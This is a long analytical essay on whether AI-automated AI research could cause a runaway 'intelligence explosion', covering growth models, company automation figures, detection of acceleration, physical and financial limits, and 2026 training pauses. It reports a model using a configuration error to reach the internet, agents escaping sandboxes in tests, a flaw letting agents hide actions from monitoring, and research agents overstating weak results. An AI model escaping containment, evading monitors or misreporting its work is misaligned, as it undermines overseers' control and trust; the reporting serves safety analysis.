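Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more and more experiments. This reply works if experiments of the same size remain informative. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 50 tests, each a tenth of the size of its largest model. An improvement that halves the compute needed for training lets it run 100 tests of that size. But the largest model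 can now be twice as big in effect, and if the tests must grow in proportion, the laboratory can still run only 50. Chan and colleagues make this point against the idea that efficiency alone removes the bottleneck.

Some evidence suggests that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing to find and confirm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, another 2025 study, led by Hans Gundlach, estimated progress in the initial training of models at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing than with a little, so a researcher who tested it only on a small scale might have underrated it.

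There are two good replies. First, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to predict more. Second, the past record may reflect companies' incentives. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with limited computing power while their stock of computers was growing quickly, but they would have strong reason to if it were fixed, as university researchers already do. Because of this possibility, which Cunningham and colleagues raise themselves, past data can't show how well research would go with a fixed stock.

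The history of the field also weakens the bottleneck argument somewhat. Computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, yet a shortage of computing or researchers has never halted progress. This is evidence against a strict limit on computing in general, but it is much weaker evidence about experiments close to the size of the largest models, which have become more expensive as the models have grown.

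An experiment could settle more of this than further statistical analysis of old papers. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each team discovers. They add that only the companies that build the largest models can afford full-scale tests. Until somebody runs such tests, the case for a singularity from software alone is weak, because the correction for computing is large enough to move every central estimate of r from above 1 to below it.

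### A speed-up without a singularity

If r is below 1, progress slows as software improves, but it can start at any pace. When AI takes over the research, the workforce could quickly grow a thousandfold. If labour has a weight of one-third, that growth multiplies research effort by ten, and with λ equal to 1, progress also becomes ten times as fast.

After the jump, the growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find. The next table starts from ten times today's pace, with β at 1 and computing power fixed, and follows progress until it is back at today's pace:

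| Effective r | Time until the pace is back to today's | Progress in that time, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.9 years | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 19 months | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 2.5 |
| ⅓ | 9 months | 1.9 |

The last row matches the example with a thousand times as many researchers. Almost two years of progress happen in nine months, and then AI improves more slowly than it does now unless companies buy more computers. That would matter a lot to a company's competitors, but the rest of the world might experience it as one unusually good year. In the first row, twelve years of progress happen in five, even though the equation has no singularity in either row.

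The size of the jump is as uncertain as r. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between researchers and computing. In this example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress at most about 30-fold. That agrees with a model in which the two inputs start with equal weight. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, the limit is about 8-fold.

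Without any such limit, the research equation gives absurd results for large jumps. As Ho and Whitfill observe, it implies that a company could make unlimited progress in five minutes by adding enough researchers, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Economists have mostly tested the equation on inputs and outputs that grew by a few percent a year. Trammell has proposed a version that limits how much extra researchers can add at any given level of software, but its exponents are harder to estimate.

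Automation is also unlikely to happen all at once. If AI takes over research tasks one after another, the jump is spread out, and progress keeps speeding up until the handover ends. This looks like the approach to a singularity even when r is well below 1. An observer could tell the two apart only by separating the effect of newly automated tasks from the effect of better software on tasks AI was already doing, or by waiting to see whether growth still sped up once no tasks were left to hand over.

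## Experiments and laboratory records of AI doing AI research

The largest AI companies have begun handing AI research over to AI, and in 2026 they started to publish figures on how far this has gone. Researchers have also run a few controlled tests, each of which shows what AI can do with one well-defined piece of research. Company figures cover a whole research programme, but the companies choose what to measure and release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

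### Research questions without a score

Most tests of AI research measure improvement on a score that a computer can check, such as a program's speed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that no computer can check. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the answers weren't online. They gave an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and browse the web by itself) one of the questions, six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

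Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

The logs show that both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

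The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Such bias could easily make a borderline paper fail, but neither paper was borderline. A repeat of one question with a different model and software (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex) failed in nearly all the same ways.

The result is weaker evidence about a whole research programme. A company that can afford a thousand attempts needs only a few to reach conference standard, and somebody who can pick those out. People could do this, as they do now, but the pace would then depend on how much they can read. The agents in this test could not tell a poor result from a good one. It is not yet known whether newer models do better, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some.

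### Tasks with a score

The results look very different when the task is to improve a number. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

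Because the task stays the same, this is good evidence that AI has become much better at such work. Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mean it trains its models 52 times as fast, since the gain depends on how much waste the starting program contains. Each model also starts from the original slow program, so the gains don't build on one another. The task therefore provides no information about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

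Anthropic also reported a more open-ended project, in which agents looked for ways for a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the two people each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

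The agents designed every experiment in that project, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The rule probably explains most of the difference from Kirgis and colleagues' test. With a score, an agent can try many variations and keep whichever works best, instead of having to decide for itself whether a result is good.

To look for that kind of judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the person's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. But when the person's choice had been strong, at 127 other moments, it preferred the models' suggestions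 only about 20 percent of the time. At these rates, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were wrong turns.

### What the companies record

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A rough calculation supports this and indicates that counting lines is a poor way to measure work. If Claude wrote four-fifths of an eightfold output, the other fifth was 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People are unlikely to have typed more than before while Claude did most of the writing, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically.

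Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Since the work would otherwise not have been done, it didn't bring the next model four years closer.

In September, the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working with no person involved). As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26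 percent in August. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The company's own models made the ratings. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&amp;D work* (Campbell, 2026) adds that other developers could produce the same index and have outsiders validate it. Nobody has yet published such a validation, but Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its staff's (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

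Even if every rating is right, the index records only the handover of tasks from people to AI, not the speed of research. Suppose its percentages are shares of working time, and the 26 percent of work led by Claude now takes no time. If the other 74 percent takes as long as before, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because supervision takes time. The index also can't reveal a runaway, because it stops at 100 percent.

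The absence of fully autonomous work is only mildly reassuring. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR also found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The later survey behind the fourfold productivity estimate had 130 respondents, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

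OpenAI's figures come closer to showing how much people still do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI estimates its agents' success rates by having an AI classifier judge their work, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed somebody to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

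According to the same report, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, added up over many agents working at once. The measure counts time spent on failed ideas the same as time that leads to a better model.

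OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Better agents probably helped, but the company had also bought far more computing power over the same period. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to match these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time. At Anthropic, code review is already a bottleneck because staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In Burtsev's terms, slow review lowers the fraction of each gain that reaches the next system.

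Companies also have reasons to publicise their successes. METR (2026), in a July note on measuring AI agents, makes this point about reports of AI's contributions to research in general, and adds that those contributions are hard to separate from human effort. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for publishing some unflattering results, such as the interventions and the 20 percent win rate, but outsiders can't see which measurements they left out.

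### Is progress speeding up?

If AI were making AI research much faster, better models should arrive sooner. People outside the AI companies can check this using the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, steady exponential progress appears as a straight line, and super-exponential progress would bend the line upwards.

The trend has sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the trend, but a two-point difference in either model's score would be enough to remove the gap.

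The bend came almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, when Claude wrote almost none of the company's code. Between February and August 2026, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it, but the industry's best scores stayed close to the old trend line.

A short record can suggest acceleration where a longer one doesn't. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it fitted two straight lines to its models' scores and compared the slopes. Progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold, to 67 points a year, if it was placed at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview. One strong model largely determined that steeper slope. At 67 points a year, the industry's best score would have gained 28 points in the next five months, but it rose by only 17 in the thirteen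 months from GPT-5 to Astra.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), also concludes that the rate of progress has not kept climbing. In a September 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic similarly reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This does not rule out a smaller effect, such as research going 1.5 times as fast.

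A good reply to Naam's argument is that measures of this kind are what METR calls intrinsically lagging, because a gain in research becomes visible only when somebody finishes and tests a model that uses it. If that takes six months, the September scores mostly reflect research from the spring, when Claude led very little of it. For the same reason, we can't use the scores to tell what happened over the summer.

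The trend can also stay steady while AI's contribution grows. Companies have been adding staff and computers very quickly, but ideas may have been getting harder to find just as quickly. If so, progress might have slowed without AI's help. Testing this would require estimating how much progress the added staff and computers would have produced on their own, and nobody outside the companies has the data to do this well. For now, the index is evidence against a large acceleration before mid-2026, but it provides little evidence about anything later.

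### How early could anyone recognise a runaway?

Even a perfect record would take time to reveal a runaway, because research results arrive irregularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how much time, using a model in which improvements, or "ideas", arrive at random moments. Each idea multiplies software efficiency, A, by the same factor. Ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^(p−1), so when the growth exponent p is above 1, each idea makes the next one come sooner on average.

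If p = 1.39 and each idea doubles A, the average waits are the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' calculation, which add up to 19 months. The actual waits vary widely around these averages, like the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter. About 39 percent are less than half their average and 14 percent are more than twice it, so two or three quick ideas in a row could easily be luck.

An observer wants to know whether ideas are speeding up in this way or arriving at a constant average rate, which would mean ordinary exponential growth. The number of ideas needed to decide, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way, depends on how big they are:

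| Effect of each idea on A | Ideas needed | Average time until then | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 9 days |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer has most of a year left after the answer becomes clear, but if it comes in doublings, research is already more than ten times as fast by then.

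The formula behind the table is fairly simple. Let h be the fractional gain from each idea, so that h = 0.01 for a gain of 1 percent. Each idea then raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = (p − 1) × ln(1 + h)

After k ideas, the logarithm of the rate is kℓ above its starting value. The evidence in a single waiting time grows roughly as the square of this difference, so n waiting times together provide evidence proportional to ℓ²(1 + 4 + 9 + … + n²), or about ℓ²n³/3. A confident decision needs a fixed amount of evidence, which makes n proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3). For small ideas and 5 percent errors, the result is

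n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

With 1 percent ideas, ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives 129, while the exact value is 130. If ideas were a thousand times smaller, the observer would need only a hundred times as many. Such ideas would arrive about a thousand times as often for the same overall growth, so the observer would decide roughly ten times sooner.

These numbers are too optimistic for any real observer. The observer in the model sees every idea as it arrives, and knows the normal rate of arrival and how strong any acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who didn't know the normal rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would guarantee a reliable answer. The model also assumes that any acceleration starts at the beginning of the record, whereas a real observer wouldn't know when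 to start looking.

### Why the date stays uncertain

In this model, the uncertainty in the forecast date shrinks in days as the date approaches, but stays the same as a fraction of the time left. After each idea, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every average wait shortened by the same factor, so its range of possible lengths shrinks by that factor too.

With doubling-sized ideas and an average wait of 19 months, the singularity has a 90 percent chance of coming in 9.7 to 31.9 months. Later, when the average wait is down to 1.9 months, the range is about 1 to 3.2 months. The top of the range is still more than three times the bottom, even for someone who knows the exact value of p.

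This makes it risky to wait for a firm date before acting. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time. In the model, it has to begin while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. The model's starting value, based on an estimate of present progress, is already down to 4.5 months. At that point there is a 14 percent chance that the singularity arrives within a year. (All of this assumes that AI has taken over the research completely, which it hasn't.)

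Uncertainty about p is a bigger problem than randomness in when ideas arrive. Li and colleagues take one published range for the returns ratio r, from about 0.7 to 2.1, and spread the probability smoothly over it. This gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1, the condition for a singularity. If one occurs, there is a 50 percent chance that it comes within 17 months, but a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The average waiting time is infinite because values of r barely above 1 put the singularity extremely far in the future. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

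### What counts as an idea

In this model, an "idea" improves AI software by a definite amount and immediately makes the next improvement come sooner. The records that companies publish don't contain ideas of this kind. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fell into 372 families of related results, so many weren't independent discoveries. A day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and some of the rest have no computer-checked proof. Even a correct theorem may not improve AI. We could therefore learn little about p by plotting manuscripts against time, however steeply the curve rose.

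Agent-hours fail for a different reason, which is that they measure research effort. Effort can triple without producing useful ideas any faster if the agents duplicate one another's work or wait for computers. Lines of code and numbers of experiments have the same weakness.

A company could get closer by logging every improvement it adopts in its main training runs, with the date and the computing saved. The log would still need a correction for new hardware, and months might pass between a discovery and its adoption. No published company record includes such a log, so outsiders have to judge mainly from finished models.

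## Limits on the loop: factories, power, finance and deliberate pauses

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR, an outside group, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make the work harder to check.

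A doubled pace could come from handing tasks over to AI, a process that has to end, or from a self-reinforcing loop. How far such a loop goes depends on what counteracts it.

### Machines that make machines

The loop inside AI research produces software. In a second possible loop, robots build and run the factories, mines and power stations that make more robots. In their 2025 essay "The Industrial Explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

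In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots did all the work, production would need only these purchases and the equipment and buildings each industry holds. A method devised by von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. With the production methods of 2017, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result.

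Most of the speed of growth comes from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories would have no workers. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, growth would rise from 3.3 to 28 percent if owners reinvested all of the output instead of a quarter, and output would double in two and a half years. For output to double in one year, machines would have to produce about three-quarters of their own value annually instead of a third. An economy of mines, power stations and factories might reach that rate, because it wouldn't need the houses and shops that make up much of today's capital.

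Binder assumes that technology stands still, so his economy grows exponentially at a constant rate and has no singularity. His estimate also assumes the economy is already automated, and getting there takes longer. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second, because power stations require so much capital.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, but buyers wanted most of them for research or publicity. Industrial robot arms, which do useful work, are a better guide to a mature market. Factories made 570,000 of them, and at the recent growth rate output would take eight years to double.

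A sudden leap in what robots can do would speed this up, but only after a delay. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is no constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Humanoids also need precision gears called reducers, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Even with huge government spending during wartime, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. If a surge in demand arrived at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

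Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years. The forecasts differ largely because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They expect that loop to matter only after companies have deployed many capable machines.

Differences in doubling time have large effects over decades. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that androids would have to increase by 73.5 percent a year from 2025 to match the human population by 2050. Their number would double every 15 months and rise about a million-fold overall. At the growth rate of robot arms, it would rise less than ninefold over the same 25 years.

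Some expect physical work to be automated much later than cognitive work. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines can take over a cognitive task after 11.5 years but a physical one only after 92. The gap follows from assuming that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that computing grows by only 22 percent a year. If computing doubled every year, the gap would shrink from 81 years to 23. The example also puts the world's AI computing in 2025 at 10²² operations a year, less than a single leading AI chip can perform. Its dates therefore have no value as forecasts, but physical skill could still need far more computing.

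*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points to much faster replication in nature. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. This shows that physics permits fast self-copying, but not that an industrial system, which must also make computer chips, could copy itself as quickly.

Adoption also takes time. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that companies must redesign their work and people must decide when to trust the systems. Binder replies that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer about the eventual outcome, but a few extra years would matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare.

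### An energy ceiling

The world uses about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry released 1 percent of that, or 1,200 terawatts, as extra heat, say from nuclear power, it would warm the planet roughly as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. So 1,200 terawatts is a reasonable estimate of where heat becomes a serious problem, and 120,000 terawatts is an extreme upper limit for industry powered by sunlight on Earth.

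Starting from today's 20 terawatts, the time to reach each ceiling is

| Energy use doubles every | Time to 1,200 terawatts | Time to 120,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 207 years | 439 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 13 years |

An automated sector that began with a thousandth of the world's energy use would need ten doublings to reach 20 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now. At one doubling a year, it would reach the lower ceiling after 16 years. Growth that fast can't last long, but before it stopped, industry would be using 60 times as much energy as the whole world does today.

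Heat and sunlight cap the level of output on Earth, because nobody can build more of either. A shortage of gears, factories or power stations only slows growth, because the loop can produce more of them. Oil is also a cap, but industry can replace it. Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and estimates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would then lengthen the doubling time from one year towards two. Scarce ores matter less, since mining is only about 1 percent of output.

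A task that only people can do would be a weak link, but Binder thinks it would limit production only late in the process. If people must do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. This assumes that the displaced workers can do the remaining task, which is more plausible for assembling boxes than for designing chip factories.

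### Chips and electricity

Until robots can build power stations, AI companies depend on ordinary suppliers for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. In its main projection, their use reaches about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, doubling every five years. If it doubled every year instead, in about six years data centres would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024.

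New supplies of chips and power arrive slowly. The chip manufacturer TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. A company can avoid some of that wait by putting gas turbines next to its data centre. Memory chips have also been scarce. In December 2025, the manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, so that it could supply AI data centres.

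More money can buy several plants at once, but it can't make the first one open much sooner. These waits set a minimum generation time for a loop that depends on new chips, which rules out a singularity in that loop but not in the software loop.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to derive a strict limit on AI progress from a data centre's power supply. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a fixed power supply limits how many bits the machines can erase each second. They prove that this limit prevents a singularity if an AI's gain from each bit grows no faster than in proportion to its capability. If the gain grows faster than that, their equations allow a singularity even with power and chips fixed.

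In the growth equation, a power cap lowers the constant k but doesn't change the exponent p. Halving k doubles the time to the singularity but doesn't prevent it. The cap therefore delays the singularity in proportion to how tight it is. Whether it does more than delay it depends on whether researchers can keep learning from a fixed supply of experiments.

### Why borrowing limits may hold growth to an exponential

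Jafari and colleagues also argue that finance keeps a company's capital from growing faster than exponentially. They write, in slightly different symbols,

dK/dt ≤ sΠ(K) − δK + b(1 − c)K

K is the company's capital, Π(K) is the most profit this capital can earn, and s is the share of profit reinvested. A fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. Outsiders will provide new money worth at most a fraction b of existing capital each year, and c is the cost of that money.

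Suppose a company's annual profit is at most 20 percent of its capital, and the company reinvests all of it. Capital wears out at 10 percent a year, and outsiders provide up to another 30 percent, less a tenth of that sum in financing costs. Growth can't exceed 20 − 10 + 27, or 37 percent a year, however large the company becomes. Easier credit would raise this limit but wouldn't make it increase with the company's size.

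The argument works only if profit rises no faster than capital. That is reasonable for a company buying more of the same machines, since it eventually runs short of sites or customers. But more capital may also buy better AI, which would raise profit, and the bound leaves this out. If the profit rate doubled every time capital grew tenfold, the equation in this example would reach infinity after 12 years even with the borrowing limit, or after 23 years with no borrowing.

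The singularity in Farboodi and colleagues' model doesn't require borrowing either. All investment comes from the economy's own savings, and the savings rate only has to stay above some positive minimum. Jafari and colleagues only sketch a proof of their financing result, so it is best to treat it as a statement about capital whose productivity has stopped improving.

A borrowing limit tied to existing capital also poorly describes how AI companies raise money, because shareholders pay for profits they expect in the future. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects large amounts of outside capital to go into robots in the same way, so it treats growth financed from the robots' own earnings as a rough lower bound.

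The cost of capital would hardly restrain an investment that good. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Interest at 20 percent a year would add about 2 percent to its price over that time. (The example leaves out electricity and repairs, and robots this capable aren't for sale yet.)

Total savings set a firmer limit. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year. An industry that invested $1 trillion this year and doubled its investment annually would need all of those savings within five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as savings did, unless its own output was already making the world much richer.

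Disappointment is a stronger financial brake in the short run. Investors who expect large profits stop putting up money if the profits don't appear. This slows a boom built on exaggerated hopes, but it wouldn't slow a loop that worked, because rising profits would attract more money.

### The pauses of 2026

None of these limits involves anyone choosing to slow down. In 2026, two leading companies did choose to, for different reasons.

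In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), after a pause of 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their own restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then repaired. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

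According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly commentary, OpenAI had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. The pause fixed specific faults but brought no lasting commitment to a slower pace.

Anthropic's delay was longer and followed no particular incident. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and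 security, and that smaller-scale research continues.

The delay is small compared with METR's estimate. At twice last year's pace, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in 12 months. Losing six full weeks would cut that to about 1.8 years' worth, and the company is losing only part of that time.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors, and it released new models on 9 November. The blogger still believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to accept the delay as real, though it doesn't show how much the delay slowed progress.

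### Could pauses work like a thermostat?

A thermostat turns on the heat without anyone deciding each time that warmth is worth the money, and it keeps heating until the room is warm. The pause that halted the Flash Crash also started automatically, under a rule the exchange had set in advance for every trader in that market. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided to start their own pauses and also decide when to end them, and neither pause bound a competitor.

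Faster progress makes such decisions harder. According to Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, and at double the pace, those weeks also mean giving up twice as much progress as they would have a year ago. Voluntary damping may therefore weaken as growth speeds up, whereas stability requires it to strengthen.

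Some evidence points the other way. An incident triggered OpenAI's pause, and faster progress might cause more incidents and so more pauses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that resembles a thermostat more closely. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading US developer. If everyone obeyed it, a wait like this would also set a minimum generation time, and its length determines how much growth it still allows. Suppose training took no time and each model doubled research capability:

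| Wait before using each new model | Largest growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 70-million-fold |
| 60 days | 68-fold |
| 90 days | 17-fold |

Training takes months, so a 14-day wait adds little delay now and would be a weak limit later. A 90-day wait would be a serious limit. Both waits have the same gap, because Anthropic exempts safety and security work and decides for itself what qualifies.

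A legal requirement would remove the fear of losing to a US competitor, and Amodei says that only law can ensure widespread compliance. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, a more modest request than a slowdown (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation.

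A US law still wouldn't bind other countries. If US companies lost 90 days twice a year while Chinese developers did not pause, a six-month lead would be gone within a year. Binder doubts that even an agreement between the two countries would last, since any third country that allowed robots would soon be far richer. This argument is strong for robots, which many countries could build, but weaker for AI research, because very few plants make the most advanced chips and governments could restrict who gets them.

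Any such rule also needs a measure of speed. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Earlier that month, OpenAI had published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and suggested that others use it for pacing. Perplexity is hard to fake if outsiders run the test. But it leaves out the later training and the tools that turn a text predictor into a research agent, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents kept getting better at AI research.

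## What researchers and forecasters expect

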